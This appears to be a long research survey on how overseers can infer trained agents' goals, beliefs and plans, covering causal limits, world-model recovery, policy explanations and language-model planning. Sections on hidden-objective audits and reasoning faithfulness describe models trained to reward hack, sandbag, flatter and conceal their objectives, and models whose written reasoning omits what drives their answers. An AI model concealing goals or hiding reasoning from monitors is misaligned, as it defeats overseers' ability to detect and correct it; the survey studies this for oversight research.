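Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its behaviour, because the agent may have unexpected beliefs about the effects of its actions. Bellot and colleagues study an observer who knows what the agent maximises and has seen the results of every decision in the training environment. They assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it acts on a model of cause and effect that correctly predicts what each decision leads to in training.

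In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to cure as many patients as possible. The patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can see. The system must now treat patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone normal blood pressure. The table shows two models the system might have learned.

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | What works in training | What works with the second drug, first model | What works with the second drug, second model |
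|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | Not normal | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Not normal | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Not normal | Neither | B | A |
| Share cured | | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% | A 80%, B 40% |

Both models fit the training data perfectly, so a system with either one would choose B in training. With the second drug, a system with the first model would still choose B, while one with the second model would switch to A. The models make the same predictions for patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already normal, but different predictions for the other 60%, because nobody has seen what happens to those patients when their blood pressure is normal.

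To find out whether any prediction is possible, Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest and largest advantage B could have in the system's model. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already normal, B cures everyone and A cures half. In the worst case for B, it cures none of the other patients and A cures all of them. B then cures 40% of all patients and A cures 80%, so B's advantage is −0.4. In the worst case for A, it cures none of the other patients and B cures all of them. A then cures 20% of all patients and B cures 100%, so B's advantage is 0.8. Since either treatment could be the better one in the system's model, the observer can't rule out either.

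Their first theorem is that the observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative would still be better if, wherever the training data provide no evidence, the alternative always failed and the decision always succeeded. For example, suppose 80% of patients already had normal blood pressure, and in the training data B cured all of them while A cured a quarter. B would then cure at least 80% of all patients and A at most 40%, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. In the original example, no result could have led to a prediction, because the training data covered only 40% of patients and the remaining 60% could always outweigh them.

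Data from several environments narrow the range of possible gaps. But if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no amount of training data can rule out either treatment. The range also widens if the system pursues something slightly different from what the observer thinks. Suppose the system has its own idea of a cure, and counts at least 90% of actual cures as cures. The worst-case gaps then become −0.64 for B and −0.82 for A. If the observer knows nothing about how the two ideas are related, both gaps could be as bad as −1, which means the data give no information.

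These limits apply to an observer who considers every grounded model possible, including medically absurd ones. A doctor who knows how the second drug works could rule out some of them, and Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of cause and effect tightens the limits. They also hope their results will support efforts to design or infer agents' world models. On the mechanistic view, access to the network could help most here, since a researcher might be able to read the system's predictions for patients on the second drug before it treats any.

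### Looking for a hidden objective

Researchers seldom know a real network's true goal, so they can't easily check whether they have inferred it correctly. One solution is to plant an objective and ask people who don't know it to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its designers did not intend, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In another such test in 2025, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could not look inside the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

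People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model as the investigator. They gave it 56 models to examine, covering 14 planted behaviours in four versions each. The behaviours included flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. In most of the models, the behaviour was far less obvious than in a model that freely discloses it.

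The versions differed in how the model had acquired the behaviour and how it had learned to hide it. The researchers trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way, an idea from Marks and colleagues' experiment. They then found prompts that made the models confess, and rewrote the answers to remove the confessions. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers, and the other half both towards those answers and away from the original confessions.

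The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's best models. It could chat with the model in every run and had one extra tool in most runs. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many openings of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
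| A second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings of answers for the model to complete | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools brought out behaviour that ordinary questions missed, without examining the model's internals. For instance, when the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession, but rarely found it with chat alone.

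Tools that read or changed the network's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. The investigator succeeded least often with models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The success rate on these was 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

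The investigator sometimes had the right evidence and did not use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. An observer who recognises goals from a list has the same difficulty when the true goal is not on the list.

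The results are better evidence about finding hidden behaviours than about finding goals. Constant flattery is a habit that may serve no further purpose, though one of the models was trained to want users to become attached to it. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that develop gradually over long training, because brief extra training on a single topic leaves clear traces in a network. But more capable investigators may make better use of the internal tools, so the low scores do not show that a network's activity lacks the necessary information.

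### An experiment to decide between the views

In a direct test, researchers would infer an agent's goal in one set of environments, then predict its behaviour in another where the candidate goals require different actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this change of environments a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", where the proxy is the rival goal.

Brown and Young have come closest to this experiment. They predicted their maze agents' choices from other choices, and also from the agents' training alone. Their method describes an agent's preferences by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulates how each round of training changes them. It uses the same 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents in this part of the study. When they fitted these settings only to agents with one round of training, the method still predicted the choices of agents with two rounds. When they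 fitted it to agents trained without distracting objects in the mazes, it also predicted the choices of agents trained with them.

Knowing an agent's training history can therefore reduce the ambiguity that its behaviour leaves. But Brown and Young's new situations were mazes with the same rules of movement and different objects. All the agents had the same type of network, and Brown and Young trained each one only once. They also did not compare their predictions with any based on the networks' internal activity.

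A fuller experiment would start with agents whose training rewarded several goals equally, as in CoinRun. One group of researchers would see only the agents' behaviour in the training levels. A second group could design new levels, as Amin and Singh propose, and a third could also examine the networks. Each group would write down its predictions before anyone ran the agents in a final set of levels. These levels would separate the goals and change what some actions do. They would also include simple tasks to check whether the agents could still navigate, so that nobody mistook a loss of skill for a different goal.

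If the second group predicted the agents as well as the third, a description based on well-chosen tests would be enough for an overseer who wants to predict behaviour. If the third group did clearly better, especially where the effects of actions had changed, the networks would contain information about goals or beliefs that the tests had not revealed. The first group's results would show how much an overseer can learn without running new tests.

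## Can a trained policy be explained as if a planner had produced it?

A planner can justify its route using its task model, but a trained network comes without one. An overseer often has a simulator that shows what the actions do. Researchers have tried to recover a model from the network's behaviour, to build a simple one from concepts that people supply, and to explain behaviour by changing the agent's surroundings. These methods can help explain a route, but they mostly assume that the agent's goal is already known.

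### Recovering a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent able to reach a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The proof covers agents that take the goal as an input, like a robot that follows instructions. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that its probabilities never change.

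The proof is a procedure for reading these probabilities off the agent's choices. Suppose the floor under the robot on the three-by-three grid is slippery, so that "right" works 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The tester wants to find this number without touching the floor. The robot must try the move from the same square ten times, returning after each try, and it can succeed in either of two ways:

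- It starts with one agreed action, and the move then works at most r times.
- It starts with a different agreed action, and the move then works more than r times.

The robot's first action shows which outcome it is aiming for. The tester repeats the question with different values of r.

| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | What the best possible agent aims for |
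|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

The agent switches between 6 and 7, which happens only if the move works between about 65% and 74% of the time. We can therefore estimate the probability from the switch to within a few percentage points. With 100 tries, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

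Real agents make mistakes, which blur the switching point. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a goal, and let δ be the agent's failure rate, so that its chance of reaching any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability and P̂ the recovered one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the slippery move, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.07 if the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals with up to 101 sub-goals. The same bound would hold for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 on goals with up to 901 sub-goals. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore have learned a lot about its environment if its goals are long enough.

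The guarantee is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the first of these agents could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the true value. An overseer worried about a rare accident can't conclude from the agent's general competence that it estimates the risk accurately.

The result also fails for agents that look only one step ahead. To have the best chance of reaching the next square in one step, the robot only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. It would choose "right" whether that worked 70% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from even perfect performance on such goals.

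They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, and their average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that simpler questions are enough. The tester can ask the robot to choose between having the move work several times in a row and having it fail once. The probability of three successes in a row is 0.34 and that of a single failure is 0.30, so the best agent aims for the successes. The probability of four in a row is only 0.24, so it aims for the failure instead. From these two choices, the tester can infer that the probability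 of the move working is between 0.68 and 0.72.

Cifuentes also extended the original theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the whole state. Cifuentes acknowledges that the second extension has the odd consequence that even an agent that sees nothing must know the probabilities, because the goals refer to hidden states it could reach without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying state. A robot that works from camera images is closer to this case.

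### Guarantees for parts of the environment

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They proved that if the current state and goal fully determine an imperfect agent's actions, then for any limit below 1, its failure rate exceeds that limit on some sufficiently long goal. We therefore learn little about the tasks an agent does well from a guarantee that depends on its worst goal.

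Their alternative examines one transition at a time, meaning one action in one state with one possible result. The tester asks the agent to choose between having this result occur exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times. If the choices are consistent with a low failure rate, the program certifies the transition and estimates its probability. The error is then at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

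The new limit on the error shrinks with 1/n instead of 1/√n when the failure rate is small. In one comparison at n = 100, it was 0.67 percentage points, while the older limit was 5.31.

Lu and colleagues also placed objects in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. This agent planned its routes with a model estimated from random walks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on a network trained by reward.

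To certify a transition, the program needs its true probability or a good estimate, for example from a simulator. An overseer can therefore use the method to check what the agent knows, but not to learn how an unfamiliar environment works. Lu and colleagues proved that without the true probability or a good estimate to check against, an observer can invent a false world model in which an incompetent agent looks competent. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about goals is similar, in that enough freedom in one part of the explanation can make almost any behaviour look sensible.

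### What a recovered model adds

Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure finds a world model from a policy and a goal.

Someone overseeing the CoinRun agent has the policy and can run the game, but does not know the goal. The theorem does not supply it, and nobody can present the agent with the necessary choices, because it learned a single task and takes no instructions.

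A recovered model is more useful for finding out what a capable, instructable agent believes. In the main theorem, the procedure recovers the true probabilities if the agent performs well in the real environment. Richens and colleagues point out that if the agent instead performs well according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. This could help with the medical system that Bellot and colleagues discuss, whose choice of treatment depended on unseen beliefs about a second drug.

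But a table of probabilities doesn't explain a route. Richens and colleagues also say they prove only that the policy encodes the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. A planner could use the recovered model to justify the agent's route, but this justification might misdescribe how the network chose it. For example, the Sokoban agent prefers short routes without measuring their length, so a justification that compared route lengths would be wrong about how it chose.

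### Explaining a foil in the user's own terms

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) looks for the one fact that answers the user's question, rather than trying to recover the whole model. It assumes that a program can simulate the task but that the program's internal representation means nothing to the user.

Their main example is a modified version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a character climbs through rooms full of hazards. The plan is to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and walk to a key, at a total cost of 20. Instead of the jump, the user suggests either continuing left or attacking the skull, an action the researchers added for the example. The simulator shows that moving left fails and that attacking has a high cost, but it provides no verbal explanation of why.

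The words come from the user, who lists concepts that seem relevant, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". For each concept, the researchers train a classifier that detects whether it is true in a given state. They also include the opposite of each concept. The program then explains the failure of moving left as follows:

1. It runs the foil in the simulator until an action fails, and lists every concept that is false at that moment. Each of these could be the missing requirement.
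2. It takes random walks from states in the plan or the foil, to collect other situations nearby.
3. Whenever the failed action works in one of these situations, it crosses out any listed concept that is false there, since the action evidently does not require it.
4. It gives a remaining concept as the explanation. If none remains, it reports that the user's vocabulary is insufficient.

Suppose the list contains "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". The character can move left on an ordinary platform with empty hands, so the program soon crosses out the first two. No observed move to the left goes through a skull, so the program keeps the third condition and reports that moving left requires no skull on the left.

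For the attack, the program has to show that the foil costs more than the plan. It looks for a concept that sets a high minimum cost for the action, which it estimates as the lowest cost among the sampled states where the concept is true. Here, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, compared with 20 for the plan. For a longer foil, the program adds up the minimum costs of the steps. If one concept per step is not enough to exceed the plan's cost, it allows two, and so on. These minimums are only as reliable as the sampling, because the random walks may have missed a state where the action costs less.

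### How confident the program can be

A concept may survive the crossing-out by luck, particularly if it is true almost everywhere. The program therefore attaches a probability to each explanation. Let q be its current confidence that a concept is a requirement, and f the share of all states in which the concept is true. After it sees the action work in a state where the concept is true, its confidence becomes

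q / (q + f(1 − q))

If q is 0.5 and the concept is true in 20% of states, one such observation raises the confidence to 0.83. If the concept is true in 90% of states, the confidence rises only to 0.53, because the concept would probably have been true there anyway. The full version also allows for classifier errors, so that one wrong reading doesn't eliminate the correct answer.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the search on four failing foils from *Montezuma's Revenge* and on two variants of Sokoban. In one variant, pushing a box either requires a switch to be on or costs 10 instead of 1 when the switch is off. In the other, pushing from pink squares costs 10. Thirteen students supplied the Sokoban concepts after playing the game. The program chose among 20 concepts for each *Montezuma's Revenge* screen, and among 36 and 64 for the two Sokoban variants.

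The program found the correct explanation every time, needing fewer than 500 samples for each *Montezuma's Revenge* foil. Its confidence in the correct cost explanations was above 0.99 in Sokoban, but only about 0.5 for three of the four *Montezuma's Revenge* foils. For those three, the missing requirements were conditions such as "no skull on the left", which are true in most states, so seeing them when the action works is weak evidence that the action requires them. The researchers intend the program to withhold explanations below a chosen level of confidence, but a level of 0.6 would have suppressed these three correct answers.

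Concepts that occur together are a harder problem. Many of the students' concepts overlapped or described the same thing, but the calculation in the experiments treated them as independent. If two concepts are true in exactly the same sampled states, taking more samples from those states can't show which one matters. CoinRun's training levels had the same problem, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

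None of these tests explained a trained policy. The researchers produced the plans and the foils by playing the games themselves, and trained a network only to provide a different kind of explanation for comparison in a user study. The program's answers are facts about the task, and they explain an agent's choice only if the agent acts on them. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that an agent may not act in line with its own model, and that the explanation could then lead people to trust the agent more than they should. They note that the answers are still useful to someone who only wants to know which of two plans is better.

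### Altering the environment until the agent does as expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu et al., 2022) explains an agent's unexpected behavior by altering the environment, rather than the observer's model as in model reconciliation. The method retrains the agent in each altered environment until it finds one where the agent does what the observer expected, then gives that alteration as the explanation.

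In one example, a taxi has to collect a passenger but first drives somewhere else. The program lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it. The taxi still makes the detour, so the walls are not the reason. The program then restores the walls, removes the need for fuel and retrains the taxi again. Now it drives straight to the passenger. The detour was a trip to the fuel station, and the observer evidently did not know that the taxi needed fuel.

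The agent doesn't need a task model, because the program works on a separate description of the environment. That description can be incomplete, and for three of the test environments the researchers had to learn part of it from experience. The program may change the description by ignoring some features of the state, dropping a requirement or an effect of an action, or removing chance, either by keeping only the most likely outcome or by letting the agent choose one. It searches for the fewest changes that produce the expected behaviour.

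Finkelstein and colleagues point out that with enough freedom to redefine states and actions, any policy can be made to match any other. The explanation is therefore informative only if every permitted change means something to the observer.

Retraining after every change is slow, so the paper compares three versions of the search. The basic version retrains from scratch. A faster one starts from the agent's existing policy and first updates the states that the change affects directly. The fastest also tries changes in groups. If removing all the walls makes no difference to the taxi's behaviour, for example, the program does not try removing each wall separately.

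The paper tested these searches in 12 environments, ten with a single agent and two with several, and allowed at most three changes. The basic version matched the expected behaviour best, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. The fastest version's lowest match in any single-agent environment was 84%. This figure is hard to interpret exactly because the paper describes the measure both as the share of states in which the agent did what the observer expected and as the share of test cases in which the search succeeded.

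The observers in these tests were programs that each expected the best policy for an incomplete version of the environment, such as one without the fuel requirement. A high match shows that the search found changes that produced the expected behaviour, but those changes may not be the facts the observer had missed, since a different change may have the same effect.

The retrained agent is also a different agent from the one being explained. The experiment shows what the training method produces in the altered environment, which Finkelstein and colleagues assume is an agent that maximises its reward. In CoinRun, the method could hide the original agent's failure to pursue the coin. An overseer might expect the agent to fetch a moved coin and see the agent ignore it. If the program then retrains the agent on levels with moved coins, the agent will probably learn to fetch them, as Koch and colleagues'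 agents increasingly did when some training levels had the coin elsewhere. The expected behaviour then appears without any change to the rules of the game.

An overseer who knew how to interpret that result could conclude that nothing in the new levels justifies ignoring the coin, and that the original agent ignores it because of what it learned earlier. Finkelstein and colleagues do not consider this case because their agents act in the same environment they were trained in.

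Other work on applying model reconciliation to reinforcement learning is at an early stage. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) sketches how a Bayesian model of the agent and its observer could generate such explanations, but leaves experiments to later work.

### Picturing the surroundings the agent needed

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) avoid retraining by asking how the surroundings would have had to differ for the agent to take the expected action. This may help someone who cannot change the agent but can change its surroundings.

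Their agent uses DreamerV3, a method that learns a world model from experience and trains the policy partly inside it. The researchers add a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it. Both models learn from the same recordings, but the reverse one receives them backwards and without the rewards. To explain an unexpected action, the program takes these steps:

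1. The user names the action that the agent should have taken.
2. The ordinary world model predicts where that action would have led.
3. The reverse model works back from that result to a state that could have come before it.
4. The program shows this state to the user as a picture.

The researchers trained four agents to make coffee in a game world with odd ingredients such as lava. Each agent trained in one fixed layout so that it would fail when anything moved. They then removed, moved or blocked an object. The generated pictures showed what the agent had expected to find and, in a user study, helped people identify what had changed.

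The study did not test whether the pictures accurately represent the agent's behavior. The reverse model learns which states tended to come before a result, and it does not use the policy. If most of its recordings come from a well-trained agent, the agent will often choose the action in those states. But recordings from early in training also contain actions that the finished agent would not repeat. A simple check would be to give the generated state to the policy and see whether it takes the expected action, but Singh and colleagues do not report one.

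The picture may also differ from the real scene in several ways, without showing which difference matters. Because it comes from the training data, it will tend to resemble the training environment. For a CoinRun agent that ignored a moved coin, the reverse model would probably produce a level with the coin at the right-hand end, since all its training levels had the coin there. That picture fits both an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end.

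### The goal taken for granted

All these methods explain how an agent reaches a goal, or what information it has about how to reach it. They make different assumptions about the goal.

| Method | What stands in for the planner's task model | Assumption about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Probabilities recovered from the agent's choices | The agent competently pursues whatever goal it receives |
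| Sreedharan and colleagues | Requirements and costs found by sampling a simulator | The set of goal states is known |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | A partial description of the environment, which the program alters | The agent maximises its reward |
| Singh and colleagues | A learned world model and its reverse | The agent is attempting the task it trained on |

These assumptions are reasonable for a taxi that surprises its passengers or a robot that follows orders reliably. They fail when the overseer suspects that the agent has learned the wrong goal, because the explanation assumes that it learned the right one.

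Suppose an overseer asks the program from *Bridging the Gap* why the CoinRun agent did not turn back for the coin. If the overseer enters "reach the right-hand end" as the goal, the program can answer that turning back would take extra steps. This answer is correct for that goal and sounds sensible. If the overseer enters "get the coin", the program finds that turning back succeeds and the agent's own route fails, so it cannot justify the route. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that an agent could adopt the user's plan when it is at least as good as its own. An overseer should also treat such a case as a warning, as with the robot that went past its parcel. The program would give no warning in an ordinary level, where the same route reaches both goals.

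Planning researchers Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) argue in *Goal Alignment* that people often specify the wrong objective because they misjudge how the agent will behave. They propose an algorithm that questions the user to find the intended goal. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes a supervisor who is confused about what certain buttons do. In this example, no reward function would both lead the agent to the outcome the supervisor wants and look correct to the supervisor.

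This work addresses mistakes in specifying the goal, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes from goal misgeneralisation. It would not have helped in CoinRun, where the agent was already rewarded for getting the coin.

An assumed goal can still be useful if the overseer treats it as a hypothesis. The overseer could generate an explanation for each candidate goal and check which explanation also accounts for the agent's behaviour in other situations. This makes the method a form of goal recognition, so it shares the weakness that it can't identify the true goal if that goal is not among the candidates.

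### A test with agents that behave alike

To show that these methods can expose a wrong goal, researchers would need agents that behave alike in ordinary levels but pursue different goals. They can train such agents in CoinRun. One group would train with the coin always at the right-hand end, and another with the coin in random places in some levels. Both would receive the same reward. The researchers would then run every agent in levels where the coin has been moved, keep the agents that clearly preferred either the coin or the end, and set the results aside.

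Each explanation method would receive the agents without group labels and explain their behaviour in ordinary levels. One judge would see only the explanations, another would see only recordings of the same levels, and both would predict which agents would fetch a moved coin. To succeed, a method would have to make the first judge's predictions clearly better than the second's. The second judge should do no better than guessing unless the two groups move in subtly different ways.

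The researchers should also test each method with a false goal. If the method still produces an equally tidy explanation, its success with the true goal is no evidence that the agent is pursuing that goal.

Existing tests are close to this, but two of them equate the agent's goal with its reward. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tests whether explanations help people tell apart agents trained on different reward functions in the same environment. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends a similar test. An explanation that simply repeated the training reward could do well in such a test, but not in one where every agent had the same reward. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) is more specific, scoring an explanation on whether it correctly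 names what the agent is pursuing at the time, such as a pellet or a ghost in Pac-Man.

As they stand, the methods would probably fail with ordinary levels alone, because they have no information that separates the two groups. They would have a better chance if the program could alter the levels and observe how the original network behaves on them, without retraining it. The search by Finkelstein and colleagues could then look for the smallest change that makes the candidate goals lead to different actions. Moving the coin would be an obvious change to try. To show that the explanation adds something, the researchers would have to give the second judge the same freedom to alter levels. Otherwise a success might only show that the altered levels were informative, which Koch and colleagues' experiment already showed without any explanation method.

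## Do language-model agents hold plans, and do they report them?

An agent built on a language model, a network trained to predict text, usually receives its goal in words and writes out its reasoning before it acts. If such a model controlled the robot on the three-by-three grid, it might write that it will go up twice and then right twice, to reach the parcel without crossing the puddle. The overseer would get answers to all three questions just by reading this.

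The model learned to write from people's explanations, so it can produce a sensible reason for a route whether or not that reason affected its choice. But a language model also reads back everything it has written before it produces the next word, so a written plan can guide the agent's later actions even if its network held no plan beforehand.

### A language model on a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The model received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and had to reach a goal square by choosing one move at a time. The grids had 7 to 15 squares on each side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

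On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves lay on a shortest route. The share fell to 78.7% on the largest grids and to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is how an agent would behave if it were heading for the goal square but sometimes misjudged the route.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Its mistakes were rare in these grids, but 75% of them took it towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% versus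 75.5%).

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Koch and colleagues' maze agent also collected keys it did not need, but its training had made keys valuable. Arghal and colleagues' prompt gave the model a different goal, and the key still attracted it. An overseer who inferred the agent's goal from the prompt would not have expected this.

### What the grid agent's activity reveals

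Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity just after it had read the prompt. Given this activity and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best probe, a small two-layer network, was right for about 70% of squares. On 11×11 grids it reached 75.7%, while a linear probe, the type that worked on the Sokoban agent, reached 39.1%. A two-layer probe can do some computation of its own, so its success is weaker evidence than a linear probe's would be that the model keeps a map in a form it uses.

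The reconstructed maps often showed the agent or the goal on several neighbouring squares and missed many of the walls. Still, the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two squares from the true ones.

A blurry map could explain some of the agent's mistakes. Suppose the goal lies directly to the agent's right, but the map reconstructed from the model's activity places it one row higher. Moving up is then a mistake on the real grid but sensible on the map. The researchers worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map at every step. On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistaken moves were optimal on that map, ranging from 37.4% in mazes to 88.4% in grids with few walls.

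Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal when there are few walls. The real grid also fitted the agent's behaviour slightly better than the map did, with about 87% of all moves optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the map. The map fitted better once the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives any move more chances to count as optimal.

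Another probe had to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so it could not use its early guesses to work out the later ones. The probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before the model had written any reasoning, and 66.5% of the time from activity after the reasoning. But it got five moves in a row right at most 7.3% of the time, using activity from before the reasoning. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, though that is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction. Probes of the Sokoban agent could read its plans much further ahead.

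Writing out its reasoning seems to focus the model's internal activity on the next move. Afterwards, the accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% to 60%, and longer plans became harder to decode. Perhaps the model no longer needs to hold the route internally once it can look back at its own text, but the text may not contain a route either. In separate tests where fog hid most of the grid, the model wrote almost entirely about its next step. It often doubled back or headed for dead ends it had already seen, and so did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model. Agents like these may not hold long plans.

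The researchers also tried to change the agent's moves by copying in the model's activity from a version of the grid with the agent or the goal moved. Copying a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers copied every layer, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the action. Copying every layer at the grid's text comes close to showing the model a different grid, so it reveals little about where a plan might be. These experiments were preliminary, but they leave the evidence for a plan much weaker in this model than in the Sokoban agent, which changed its route when researchers edited its plan.

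### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers have stronger evidence for a simpler kind of plan, in which a model considers rhymes before writing a line rather than only when it reaches the end. In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The team looked at features, which are patterns of activity that researchers have linked to particular concepts. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

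The team tested whether the model used these features by suppressing them and switching on a feature for "green". This changed the ending only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, switching on a chosen word at that point made the line end with that word 70% of the time, and the model rewrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. Suppressing "rabbit" in the original poem also changed the words leading up to the ending, to ones that suited "habit".

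The model therefore picks a word in advance and then chooses words that lead to it, much as a planner can work backwards from a goal. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features, or the model does not always plan.

Models from more than one company plan ahead in this way. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports such planning in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The method takes the difference between a model's average activity on two sets of examples and adds it to the model's activity at a chosen point in the text. This changed both forward planning, where the model chooses a later word in advance, and backward planning, where it fits the earlier words to that choice.

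However, the rhyming experiments test planning only a few words ahead, and the model needs no new information to reach the rhyme. An agent that repairs software over several hours has to respond to results it could not have foreseen. It might plan every step in advance, or hold only the next step and a rough idea of the outcome. An overseer can't tell from these experiments which kind of plan the agent has.

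### When the written reasoning leaves out the reason

The Anthropic team also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and then to explain how it got the answer. It said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. Its internal activity showed a different method. One group of features computed the approximate sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The team points out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process.

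That explanation came after the answer. Reasoning that a model writes beforehand could be more reliable, because the model may depend on it. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by inserting hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, faithful reasoning would mention it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

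They then trained a model on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned the reward. It learned to give the wrong answer almost every time, but in most of the test environments it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have had little chance of noticing what the model was pursuing.

The models in these tests could follow a hint without writing anything about it. On harder tasks, a model may need to write out its reasoning to keep track of intermediate steps. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that researchers at Google DeepMind found written reasoning to be more faithful when the model cannot complete the task without it. A written plan should therefore be most reliable when the task is too long for the model to plan silently.

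As models improve, fewer tasks meet that condition. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An overseer therefore can't assume that today's models have to write out their plans just because models did a year ago.

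### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

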